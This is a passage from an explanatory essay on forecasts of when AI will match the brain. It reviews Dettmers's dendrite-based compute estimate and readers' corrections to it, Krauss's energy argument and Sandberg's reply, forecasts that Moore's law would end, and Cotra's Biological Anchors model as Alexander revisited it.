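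2. Electric charge spreads along the dendrites. He modelled this as a convolution, the operation that a filter performs.
3. If enough charge builds up in a dendrite, it produces a local spike that strengthens signals in neighbouring branches. Networks have a similar step, max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood.
4. When the charge in the cell body passes a threshold, the neuron usually fires, but not always. He likened this to dropout, in which a programmer randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

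He concluded that one neuron resembles an entire convolutional network. To work out how much computation this required, he needed the size of each filter. People take about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object consciously, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video, so he gave each filter five time steps. He based the other dimensions on the number of dendrites and their branches.

The number of operations grows quickly with the number of synapses and dendrites, as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, show. Each has about 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites, and Dettmers assumed ten branches per dendrite. With five time steps, that makes 500,000 inputs and a filter with 50,000 entries, which multiply to 25 billion operations each time the cell updates. The same method gives only 4,500 for a granule cell, the small type that makes up more than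 half of the brain's neurons. At 200 updates per second, the Purkinje cells together would need 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, although only about one neuron in 860 is a Purkinje cell.

Dettmers gave 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A reader, Takayuki Muranushi, wrote out the multiplication, which uses an average neuron:

8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 200 updates per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (50 dendrites × 5 branches × 5 time steps) = 1.075 × 10^21

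Dettmers called this a lower bound because he had left out much of what the brain does, including changes in neurons' proteins and gene activity, the work of non-neuronal glial cells, and learning. But these omissions make it a lower bound only on the computation needed to simulate the brain in his way. It would be a lower bound on what AI needs only if no other method could do the same job with less computation.

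### From 10^21 to a date

Dettmers represented existing machines with Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer in the standard rankings. He used its score on HPCG, a newer test that requires processors to exchange more data and, he argued, comes closer to practical use. He preferred it to LINPACK, the test behind those rankings, because LINPACK mostly measures arithmetic. Tianhe-2 reached 0.58 petaFLOP/s on HPCG, or 5.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The brain figure is about 1.9 million times higher, or 21 doublings.

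He gave three dates for when a supercomputer would match the brain. If speed doubled every 1.8 years, his average for the previous sixty years, the date would be 2053. If it doubled every three years, the date would be 2078. Both dates follow from 21 doublings starting in 2015. He attributed the third date, 2037, to Moore's law, but 21 doublings by then would require one about every year. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would give 2057.

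Dettmers favoured the three-year rate because network connections between processors improved at about that pace and he expected them to become the bottleneck. He said the date might fall after 2100, since his brain figure was a lower bound and HPCG overstated how well supercomputers could run neural networks. The second reason is questionable because his brain figure excludes the compute needed for learning, yet he discounted the hardware's performance for the difficulty of synchronising a network's parameters across many processors, which is mainly a problem in training.

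Dettmers also compared the brain with the world's fastest computer, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had mostly considered one that cost $1,000. At the growth rates he assumed, affordable machines would match the brain even later than the fastest one did. A reader writing as J R argued that engineers could leave out the general-purpose parts of a processor and build chips only for neural networks. In 2016 J R pointed to a start-up that was designing such a chip, and said that the growth of practical computing power no longer looked so certain. Dettmers replied that these chips might be the future.

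### Whether better algorithms could need less

Dettmers expected readers to say that AI would need less computing power than the brain because programmers would find better algorithms. He called this "rather arrogant", since nobody knew how the brain learns. He also argued that evolution had made the brain efficient. Neurons use a lot of energy, and an animal has almost exactly as many as its diet can support. Humans could support such large brains only after they learned to cook. He reasoned that an organ that uses so much energy must have been under strong pressure to get the most out of every calorie.

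This is a serious argument about energy, but it doesn't settle how much arithmetic a computer would need. Evolution had to use living cells rather than transistors, so a brain may use energy very efficiently and still perform steps that a computer could skip. One reader compared Dettmers's reasoning to writing a program in a slow language, running it on the smallest machine that could handle it, and concluding that a faster language would not allow a smaller machine. Another, William, suggested that the brain's billions of neurons may be sufficient for a task without being necessary. His example was recognising handwritten digits, which a program can do without a neural network.

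Dettmers also objected that engineers could prove the promise of better algorithms by succeeding, but that nobody could ever disprove it. That is a fair complaint about a forecaster who simply assumes that better algorithms will arrive. His own claim can't be proved, but a single machine that matched people with less than 10^21 FLOP/s would disprove it. To forecast a date after 2080, he needed some reason to think that nobody would build such a machine, and the brain's complexity is only weak evidence for that.

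Dettmers came closest to granting the point when he discussed aeroplanes. A bird's flight is extremely complicated, but engineers can describe an aeroplane's in terms of air flowing around a wing. He saw some truth in the comparison and agreed that AI researchers need not copy every detail of the brain. He still had to decide which details mattered, and he settled on the electrical and chemical signals in his model, partly because they resembled the neural networks that already worked.

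### Errors in the sum

Several readers thought that Dettmers had multiplied where he should have added. Muranushi noted that some convolutions can be done one dimension at a time, storing the intermediate result. A three-by-four filter then takes seven operations per input instead of twelve. With this change he got 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 25 times lower than Dettmers's figure. At one doubling every 1.8 years, that brings the date forward by eight years. Another reader warned that the shortcut works only for filters that can be separated in this way. Dettmers promised to look into it and update his calculations.

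A reader named Herbert made a more damaging objection. The formula pairs every synapse on a neuron with every branch of every dendrite, but a synapse sits on one branch and directly affects the voltage only there. A program could add up the inputs on each branch and then combine the branches. This would mean adding the two brackets in Muranushi's version of the formula instead of multiplying them, which would reduce the work for each update from 62.5 million operations to about 51,000. The total would then be 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1/1,200 of Dettmers's figure and about 40 times Kurzweil's.

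Dettmers first replied that the standard formula for the amount of computation in a convolution multiplies all the dimensions. When Herbert pressed him, he conceded that this was "problematic in my model". He still thought the approximation fair, because the brain works continuously and computers in steps, and he knew of no better way to put the two in one model. But his answer does not explain why a program would have to calculate a synapse's effect on branches other than its own.

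The time steps also raise the total. A program can keep a neuron's current state in memory and update it, without going back over the last five steps for every synapse and branch, which lowers the figure to about 2 × 10^17. If the program also computes only when a signal arrives, and each synapse receives one signal per second (the upper end of Carlsmith's range), the figure falls to about 10^15. These are not estimates of what the brain needs, and a model with more biological detail would need more computation. They show that most of the gap between 10^21 and Carlsmith's preferred figure comes from how Dettmers set up the calculation, and little of it from discoveries about dendrites.

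His figure may be too low because of a mistake. At 200 updates per second, five steps take only 25 milliseconds, but he derived the five steps from a period of 80 to 200 milliseconds. Covering that period would take 16 to 40 steps, and because the number of steps appears twice in his formula, the total would rise at least tenfold. He could instead have kept the five steps and updated each neuron 30 times a second, the frame rate of ordinary video, which would lower the total to about 1.6 × 10^20.

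### Simulating a brain and matching its abilities

A reader named Anton used transistors to explain a deeper problem, which would remain even if the sum were correct. Engineers have very detailed models of how current flows through a transistor, and these take a great deal of computation to run, but the transistor itself is only a switch. Multiplying the computation needed to run one such model by the number of transistors in a processor would greatly overestimate what the processor can do. Carlsmith's test on the V100 chip produced this kind of error.

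Dettmers told Anton that the point was "quite right". He added that researchers could remove 90 percent of the parameters from some neural networks without making them any worse, so much of the activity in a network, and perhaps in a brain, may be useless. But he suspected that a learning system has to go through a lot of useless activity to find what is useful, so he thought a model that requires a lot of computation was still reasonable. This argument applies better to training a network than to running it, because a network that needs all its parameters while it learns may need only a tenth of them afterwards. His 10^21 is supposed to be the computation needed to run a brain that has already learned.

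Another reader, Mark Gubrud, made a similar distinction within the brain. He thought that moment-to-moment behaviour depends on electrical signals between neurons, and that most of the complicated chemistry inside them serves learning, which changes the network over time. If so, the proteins Thagard discussed and the gene activity Dettmers described would add little to the computation needed for moment-to-moment behaviour. Gubrud did not claim to have proved this, and slower chemical changes may affect behaviour directly, as Thagard's examples of mood and decision-making suggest.

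Takuya Matsuda, who also commented on the post, described a 2016 simulation of a cat's cerebellum that had a billion neurons and ran in real time on a Japanese supercomputer with a speed of 2 petaFLOP/s. That is at most two million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s for as many neurons as a human brain has. Dettmers's formula gives 12.5 billion FLOP/s per neuron, some 6,000 times as much. He answered that such simulations are too simple and explain little about what the brain is doing. He may well have been right, but then the computing power a simulation uses is a poor measure of ability. A simulation can reproduce the activity of a billion neurons with little computing power and do nothing useful, or use far more because it includes details that the useful work does not require.

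Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy avoids some of this difficulty because he needed to model the brain's mechanisms only in as much detail as its tasks require. A newly discovered process inside neurons therefore raises his estimate only if a machine must reproduce that process, or run something that takes as much computation, to do what people do. Moravec gave a similar reply in 1998 to a critic who pointed to structures inside neurons.

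The higher figures matter most to people who hope to create AI by copying a brain in detail without understanding it. They can't leave out a process until they know it makes no difference, so each process discovered inside the neuron may add to the computing power they need. Gubrud thought Dettmers had correctly answered those who expected to reach human-level AI this way. AI researchers mostly look instead for any method that performs the task on the machines they have.

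Scott LeGrand, another reader, questioned whether human ability was the right threshold. An octopus has about 500 million neurons and can plan and solve problems. LeGrand thought a computer virus with similar intelligence could keep changing itself to escape detection, and would need far less computing power than a human mind. Dettmers largely agreed. He expected specialised programs to reach human-like ability in their own fields with much less computation, and told another reader that AI would "dominate the world by 2035", though without any significant intelligence. His late dates were for a machine that could understand many fields and improve itself without human help.

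About five years after the post, in forum comments under the name tim_dettmers, he wrote that his opinion had not changed and that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". By then he relied mainly on the physical limits of chips, which he discussed again in a 2025 essay. His claim applied only to AGI defined strictly, as a system that responds as reasonably as a competent person and makes no silly mistakes. He wrote that he would roughly agree with the forecast of Ethan, another contributor to the discussion, if the definition allowed such mistakes and required only that the system solve problems better than people on average.

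## Claims that energy and chip physics put brain-level machines out of reach

In 2015 Lawrence Krauss argued that a machine as powerful as the brain was more than a century away because of the electricity it would need. Other physicists and engineers had been predicting since the early 2000s that chips would soon stop improving.

### Krauss's 120 years

Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, made the argument in one paragraph of a short essay for the website Edge, which had asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. It has four steps:

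1. With the computers of 2015, a machine with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts (10^13 watts), within a factor of two of all the power humanity used.
2. The brain uses about 10 watts, so it is 10^12 times as efficient.
3. Over the previous decade, the number of operations a computer could perform per watt had doubled about every three years.
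4. A factor of 10^12 is about 40 doublings, which would take about 120 years.

Krauss added that every doubling needs a fairly radical change in technology. He thought 40 doublings were extremely unlikely unless engineers changed the way computers compute. He saw practical difficulties in building a self-aware machine, but no obstacle in principle.

Moravec and Kurzweil used the same formula, with speed in place of energy efficiency. Anders Sandberg, who had criticised Moravec's retina estimate in 1998, replied to Krauss in a blog post and then in a paper. Most of his reply concerned the physics, though he remarked in passing that work on AI risk does not depend on brain-level machines arriving early.

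### What 10 terawatts would buy

Krauss did not say how many operations per second his machine would perform. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, calculated a figure from its power use. He estimated that the world's computers used 25 nanojoules per operation on average, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second. That is 400,000 times Carlsmith's preferred figure of 10^15. Among the published estimates Sandberg had collected, only Thagard's count of proteins was in the same range.

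With graphics processors at one nanojoule per operation, the implied figure rises to 10^22. Sandberg found this hard to believe because a single graphics processor could already transcribe speech fairly well. Transcribing speech is a small part of what a brain does, but he doubted it was as little as one part in 10^11.

Builders could also buy much more efficient hardware than the average computer. Sandberg noted that Nvidia's Titan X graphics card performed 6.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s on 250 watts, or 0.04 nanojoules per operation. A machine made of these cards could reach 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s on 16 gigawatts, about a six-hundredth of Krauss's figure. For 10^15 FLOP/s, it would need about 160 cards and 40 kilowatts. Cutting 40 kilowatts to 10 watts would take 12 doublings in efficiency, or 36 years at Krauss's pace. Most of his 120 years therefore came from an unstated and very high estimate of the brain's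 computing power, combined with inefficient hardware.

Other researchers had estimated the brain's computing power from its energy budget and got much lower figures. Sandberg described a 1989 calculation by Ralph Merkle, who also started from 10 watts. Merkle divided this by the energy a nerve signal uses to jump from one gap in a fibre's insulation to the next, about 5 × 10^-15 joules. This gave 2 × 10^15 jumps per second, and he concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. The figure implied by Krauss's argument is 40,000 times the top of that range.

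### Landauer's principle

Landauer's principle, the basis of Carlsmith's limit method, gives a separate reason to doubt such a high figure. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, the physicist Jess Riedel explained why erasing a bit must release heat. A stored bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it leaves only one. This lowers the memory's entropy, which measures how many states a system might be in. Total entropy can't fall, so the computer has to raise the entropy of its surroundings by releasing heat, and the minimum amount of heat depends on their temperature.

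Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this gives the 3 × 10^-21 joules that Carlsmith used. Markov (2014) reports in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that experimenters confirmed this minimum, known as Landauer's principle, in 2012.

Sandberg divided the brain's 20 watts by 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit and concluded that the brain could perform at most 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations (ones that erase information) per second. His energy per bit was less than half the value given by Landauer's formula. The correct value gives a limit of 7 × 10^21 erasures per second, which is the figure in Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy.

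The lower limit makes Krauss's figure harder to defend. When a computer multiplies two eight-bit numbers and keeps only an eight-bit result, it erases at least eight bits. A brain that performed 4 × 10^20 such operations per second would release about 9.5 watts even at the theoretical minimum, nearly all the power Krauss allowed it. If he had instead meant a machine built from the best graphics cards of 2015, his 10 terawatts would power 2.5 × 10^23 operations per second, more than the brain could do even if each erased only one bit.

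The brain probably uses far more energy than the physical minimum for its computation. Sandberg cited a study by Monteforte and Wolf in which a network of simulated neurons lost about one bit of information each time a neuron spiked. At that rate, the whole brain would lose about 10^11 bits per second, and erasing that many bits takes less than a billionth of a watt. Riedel added that most activity in brain tissue, such as cell maintenance, produces entropy without computing anything. Neither point proves that the brain does fewer than 4 × 10^20 operations per second, because an operation that erases no information has no minimum energy. But for Krauss's figure to be right, the brain would have to compute in the unusual way of not erasing information, or be almost perfectly efficient.

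### The doubling time

Sandberg also rejected Krauss's doubling time of three years. He cited a 2011 study by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and colleagues and wrote that the energy needed for an operation halves every 1.57 years. At that pace, 40 doublings would take 63 years, and the machine would arrive in 2078 instead of 2135.

Krauss was closer to the truth here, because the shorter doubling time described the long trend since the 1940s, which had already slowed. Koomey (2015), introducing his article *Efficiency's brief reprieve*, reported that the efficiency of processors running at full output had doubled only every 2.7 years since 2000. A later article in Electronic Design gave 2.9 years for servers between 2009 and 2016. Computers that sit idle most of the time had improved faster because engineers had reduced their idle power use, but this would not help a machine that computes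 continuously. At 2.7 years per doubling, Krauss's gap would take 108 years to close.

### Whether a machine must run on 10 watts

Krauss compared a machine's power consumption with the brain's and calculated how many years it would take for the two to be equal. But a machine can be useful long before it is as efficient as a brain, because its owner can buy more electricity. How soon it becomes useful depends on how much the owner is willing to buy.

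A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor and costs $100,000 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is far too much for a machine that does one person's job, though a government or large company might pay it for a single machine that did something no person could. A machine that replaced a worker who costs $50 an hour could use at most 500 kilowatts before its electricity cost more than the worker, ignoring the cost of the machine itself. The table starts from Krauss's 10 terawatts and shows the wait from 2015.

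| Power the machine may draw | Gain in efficiency needed | Doublings | Wait at 3 years each | At 2.7 years | At 1.57 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 watts | 10^12 | 40 | 120 years | 108 years | 63 years |
| 500 kilowatts | 2 × 10^7 | 24 | 73 years | 65 years | 38 years |
| 1 gigawatt | 10^4 | 13 | 40 years | 36 years | 21 years |

If the machine may draw a gigawatt, Krauss's wait falls by two-thirds, with the rest of his argument unchanged. If the estimate also starts from the Titan X's 16 gigawatts, only four doublings remain, which would take 12 years at his pace. If the machine needs only 10^15 FLOP/s, it would have drawn 40 kilowatts in 2015, already well below the $50-an-hour ceiling, so energy was no obstacle.

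Jacob Cannell made a similar point in the discussion of his essay *Brain Efficiency*. He rated the brain's energy efficiency so highly that another writer replied with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, but Cannell did not think a machine had to match the brain. He estimated that a brain-sized neural network might use a kilowatt, 100 times as much power as the brain. He thought this hardly mattered because human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the raw energy they use.

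Sandberg also rejected the assumption that a person and a machine need the same energy for the same mental task. A detailed model of a neuron's electrical currents takes about 1,200 FLOP to simulate a millisecond, while a simpler one by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and may reproduce the behaviour that matters. Specialised chips could save another factor of 10 to 100. Computers are also much better suited than brains to some tasks, such as sorting a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. He accepted that brains could have the advantage in other tasks, since nobody yet understood intelligence well enough to know the minimum energy it requires. That uncertainty also weakens Krauss's argument, which depends on a firm lower limit on the energy needed for thinking.

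Stiefel and Coggan (2023) continued Krauss's line of argument in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, calling the energy needs of semiconductor computers a significant and perhaps insurmountable barrier to any AGI. According to *Brain inspired energy AI 2026* (2026), they calculated that mimicking the human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. They took their benchmark from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in detail, so it measures the energy needed to copy every cell in a brain rather than to match the brain's abilities.

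### Forecasts that Moore's law would end

Krauss granted that Moore's law might continue unabated, but many engineers and physicists did not. In the early 2000s, a National Academies volume reported a widespread belief that conventional scaling, the steady shrinking of transistors, would end by the end of 2016 and perhaps by 2010. Such forecasts did not estimate how much computing power AI would need, but they bear on the premise that affordable machines will keep getting faster.

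One of the earliest dates came from Laszlo Kish of Texas A&M University, who argued in *End of Moore's law* (2002) that thermal noise could halt progress within six to eight years. Heat makes the voltage in a circuit fluctuate at random, and the fluctuations grow as the parts shrink. Designers were also lowering the operating voltage to save power, so noise would eventually flip bits. *Noise threatens Moore's Law* (Dumé, 2002) reports that Kish expected trouble once transistors shrank from about 100 nanometres to about 40, and saw no remedy except to stop packing them more densely.

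A year later, Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, analysed the smallest possible electronic switch, in which a barrier keeps one electron on one side or the other. If the barrier is thinner than about five nanometres, the electron can pass through it by quantum tunnelling, so a reliable switch needs a higher barrier and more energy. They put the minimum size at about 1.5 nanometres, a sixth the size of the smallest transistor part the industry then planned for 2016.

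Heat would become a problem well before that. Switches of the minimum size, packed as tightly as possible and running at full speed, would give off about a thousand times as much heat per square centimetre as the surface of the sun. Known cooling methods could remove only a few hundred watts per square centimetre. Zhirnov and colleagues concluded that designers would soon have to choose between more transistors and faster ones. They expected further shrinking to become very difficult at the 22-nanometre "node" (a generation of manufacturing technology), and suggested that going further might require new transistor shapes.

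The physicist Michio Kaku also cited heat and power use in his forecast. Gelber (2012), *Famous Physicist Predicts the End of Silicon-Based Computing*, quotes him as expecting Moore's law to collapse "in about ten years or so". Robert Colwell, a director at the US defence research agency DARPA, gave a similar date in a talk reported in Computerworld New Zealand's *Lapsing Moore law opens up opportunity chip design*. He picked 2020 as the earliest year and 7 nanometres as the likely node, though he was willing to consider 2022. Unlike Kaku, he predicted in his slides, Colwell (2013), *The Chip Design Game at the End of Moore's Law*, that economics would end Moore's law before physics did.

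### Which limits proved real

Heat almost immediately forced the choice that Zhirnov and colleagues had described. In 2004 Intel cancelled a processor designed to run at four billion cycles per second because it would have needed awkward cooling. Industry planners had once expected chips at the 45-nanometre node to run at ten billion cycles per second, according to Markov, but those chips reached three to four billion.

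The cause was the end of Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. Shrinking a transistor's length and width by 30 percent cuts C by 30 percent and lets twice as many transistors fit on a chip. If engineers also lower V by 30 percent, they can raise f by 40 percent and each transistor will use only half as much power as before. The chip then has twice as many transistors, all faster, and gives off no more heat.

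This stopped working when the voltage reached about one volt. Below that, transistors leak current even when they are switched off. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) described chip design as "leakage-constrained". They calculated that with further shrinking at a constant voltage, a chip's heat would double with each generation if clock speed rose by 40 percent, and would rise by 40 percent even if clock speed stayed the same. Power per transistor kept falling after about 2006, but more slowly than transistor size, so chip makers stopped raising clock speeds. The slower efficiency gains that Krauss had noticed were partly a result.

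Kish was right that the voltage could not keep falling, but the cause was leakage, not the noise he had worried about. He was wrong that this would stop engineers from packing transistors more densely. The insulating layer at a transistor's control terminal had become only a few atoms thick and leaked badly. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) describes how manufacturers redesigned this layer in 2007 with materials such as hafnium oxide. They later turned to fin-shaped transistors, which control the current better, much as Zhirnov and colleagues had suggested. Markov explains that manufacturers also got past an apparent limit set by the wavelength of light. They distorted the stencils so that the blurred image came out right, which let them print features far smaller than their lasers' 193-nanometre wavelength.

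Moore's law held for longer than these forecasts predicted, if measured as Moore did, by the number of components on a chip. APNIC's *Chipping away at Moore's Law* (2023) puts the largest chips of the mid-2020s at about 100 billion transistors. Colwell's economic forecast is harder to call wrong. The analyst Linley Gwennap said in The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* that Moore's law was already over from an economic standpoint, and Intel's chief executive had admitted that its progress had slowed.

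The limit on clock speed held back neural networks less than most other programs. Power rises with the square of the voltage, so two processors at half the speed and 70 percent of the voltage can do the work of one for about half the power. This works only if the work can be split, and Sandberg pointed out that neural networks mostly repeat the same action on many pieces of data, which is why graphics processors suit them. In the slides where he announced the end of Moore's law, Colwell had already written that specialised hardware might again become worth building, with gains in efficiency and performance of 100 to 1,000 times.

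## Biological Anchors and the dispute over whether computing power can date AI

Moravec, Kurzweil and Krauss all estimated the computing power needed to run a machine as powerful as a brain. By the 2010s, some researchers were asking how much computation it would take to produce one, which is a far larger requirement. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years, and evolution needed far more to produce a brain that learns so quickly.

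Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* started from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it. Engineers with enough computing power could therefore, in principle, do the same by simulating evolution. They concluded that a straightforward replay of evolution would stay out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, though a well-designed search might need much less computing power. They also warned against reading too much into evolution's success on Earth, because anyone who asks how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, however rarely that happens.

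Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) when someone could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander, in his 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay *Biological Anchors*, gives her results as a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

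Cotra and her employer, Open Philanthropy, were worried about AI, and Open Philanthropy wanted the forecast to guide its spending on AI safety. Her work still belongs with the other arguments from computing power because her median date was late due to the amount of computation she thought AI would need. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* judged it likely that the forecast had strongly influenced AI safety researchers, though few people had probably read all of its 200-odd pages. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the influence was harmful. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he argued that bad forecasts of this kind had steered funding and invited readers to prove him wrong.

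### Six estimates of the training requirement

Cotra's main calculation applies to a neural network like those of 2020:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model performs for each second of human-like work. Cotra used 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for designs that were still cruder than nature's.
- P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Existing networks perform a fairly steady number of operations per parameter, which gave her about 3 × 10^14.
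- K × P^α is the number of training examples. She put α at about 0.8 on the evidence of existing networks, so a model ten times as large needs about six times as many examples.
- H is the "horizon", the number of seconds of experience it takes to find out whether the model did well on an example.

H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback immediately, but feedback on running a company might take years. She thought any value from one second to several years was plausible and divided this range into three. The typical requirement is seven orders of magnitude higher for the longest range than for the shortest, and H alone accounts for about six of them.

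She called each estimate an anchor or a hypothesis, and weighted it by how likely she thought it was to be right:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, raised about 1,000-fold | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network with a typical horizon of half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
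| Medium horizon | Network with a typical horizon of nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Network with a typical horizon of one year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

She raised the lifetime figure because machines learn much more slowly than children. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and the game-playing program AlphaStar practised for 10,000 lifetimes.

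For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she rated at 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time, evolution performed 10^25 FLOP every second for about 10^16 seconds, or about 10^41 FLOP in total. She thought this was probably far more than engineers would need. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP to train, less than evolution performed in a single second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals, but it could play the strategy game StarCraft.

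Cotra also used AlphaStar to argue against low compute requirements. The program had cost about $1 million to train, and she argued that companies would already have spent much more if that could have produced transformative AI. She therefore gave almost no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's. But if companies had not yet noticed what larger training runs could do, their failure to pay for one was weak evidence that it would not have worked.

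### From a requirement to a date

To estimate a date, Cotra needed three more forecasts: how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement, and how much someone would spend on training. In 2020, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. She expected the price to halve every 2.5 years and the requirement every two to three years. She thought the largest training budget would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years.

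A training run requiring 10^33 FLOP would have cost $10^16, or ten quadrillion dollars, in 2020. By 2025, cheaper computing and better algorithms would each have cut the cost by a factor of four, to about $600 trillion. That is 19 doublings more than a budget of $1 billion. The gap narrows by about 1.3 doublings a year (0.4 from falling prices, 0.4 from better algorithms and 0.5 from rising spending), so someone could afford the run in about 2040, for roughly $170 billion. Cotra's overall median was later because many of her anchors required more than 10^33 FLOP and because she expected each trend to level off eventually. She also assumed that if even the evolution anchor was too low, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

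She had put most of her work into the requirement. Her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, described the numbers as "very much in flux", and she called the three later forecasts much more tentative than the anchors. Several reviewers focused on those forecasts. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that she had used a single number for each trend, so her range of dates left out her uncertainty about all three. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later called her overall forecast overconfident for the same reason. The economist David Roodman mainly criticised her "ecumenical" approach, in which she divided her probability among several anchors, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*.

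Cotra did publish alternative forecasts. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* records that her chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 2 percent on conservative assumptions, 18 percent on her best guess and 45 percent on aggressive ones. The conservative median was 2090. In 2022 Alexander changed the model's weights, lowered its spending limit and made computing prices fall more slowly, but made algorithms improve faster. These changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065. That small shift made the forecast look more robust than it was, because his changes partly cancelled out and even his faster rate for algorithms was well below the rate researchers later measured.

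### What happened to the growth rates

In 2026, Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He compared Cotra's growth rates, and similar ones in a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, with figures from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown about 10.7-fold. They were fairly close on spending and the price of computing, though they had left out the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was expecting algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when Epoch AI's figure was 3 times.

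Alexander put the distance to human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between Cotra's medium-horizon anchor and the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar. The table shows how long it would take to close that gap if some or all of the rates were corrected.

| Rates used | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3.6-fold | 22 years |
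| Physical computation corrected | 4.6-fold | 18 years |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 years |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 years |

Starting from 2020, the corrected growth rates close the gap by about 2032 and the expected rates by about 2042. Cotra's median was even later, partly because she expected growth to slow. Her assumptions imply growth of only about 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

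Her figure for algorithms came mainly from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much computation later programs needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because image classification is a narrow task with a clear score, and she expected progress on transformative AI to be harder. That adjustment accounts for about a third of her error. The rest came from treating image classifiers as a guide to the most advanced AI. Alexander explains that researchers had already found the easy improvements for matching AlexNet, while the most advanced systems had much more room to improve.

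The measured rates are uncertain too. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of Davidson's model that also uses Epoch AI's data, puts growth at about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original. It gets 12 by multiplying four- to fivefold growth in physical computation by a threefold gain from algorithms. Researchers can count physical FLOP fairly well, but they have to infer the gain from algorithms, which differs between tasks and may not act as a simple multiplier. Even estimates of how quickly hardware becomes more cost-effective range from 35 to 60 percent a year, depending partly on the years measured. If algorithms had improved only twofold a year, closing the gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take 14 years instead of 12, still much less than 22.

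The revision also shows how much the date depends on the computing requirement. Davidson's model originally put full automation of the economy in 2040, and the new growth rates alone moved this to late 2034. To reach about 2030, the revision also assumes that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. This cuts the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. The revision's evidence for the 2.5 percent is suggestive at best, and it treats anything from 1 to 10 percent as plausible. Alexander wrote that correcting the growth rates was enough to bring Davidson's date to 2030, but in this revision the new rates account for only about half of the change.

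Alexander also thought that experience had ruled out the shortest horizon, because existing systems could do most tasks that take a person seconds and were still not AGI. He relied on work by METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. But task length is different from Cotra's H, which is how long a model must wait for feedback while it learns. A model that learns mostly by predicting the next word can do tasks that take hours. If anything, this supports the researchers who told Cotra that this kind of prediction would account for most of the computation used in training.

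### Whether the brain is a useful guide

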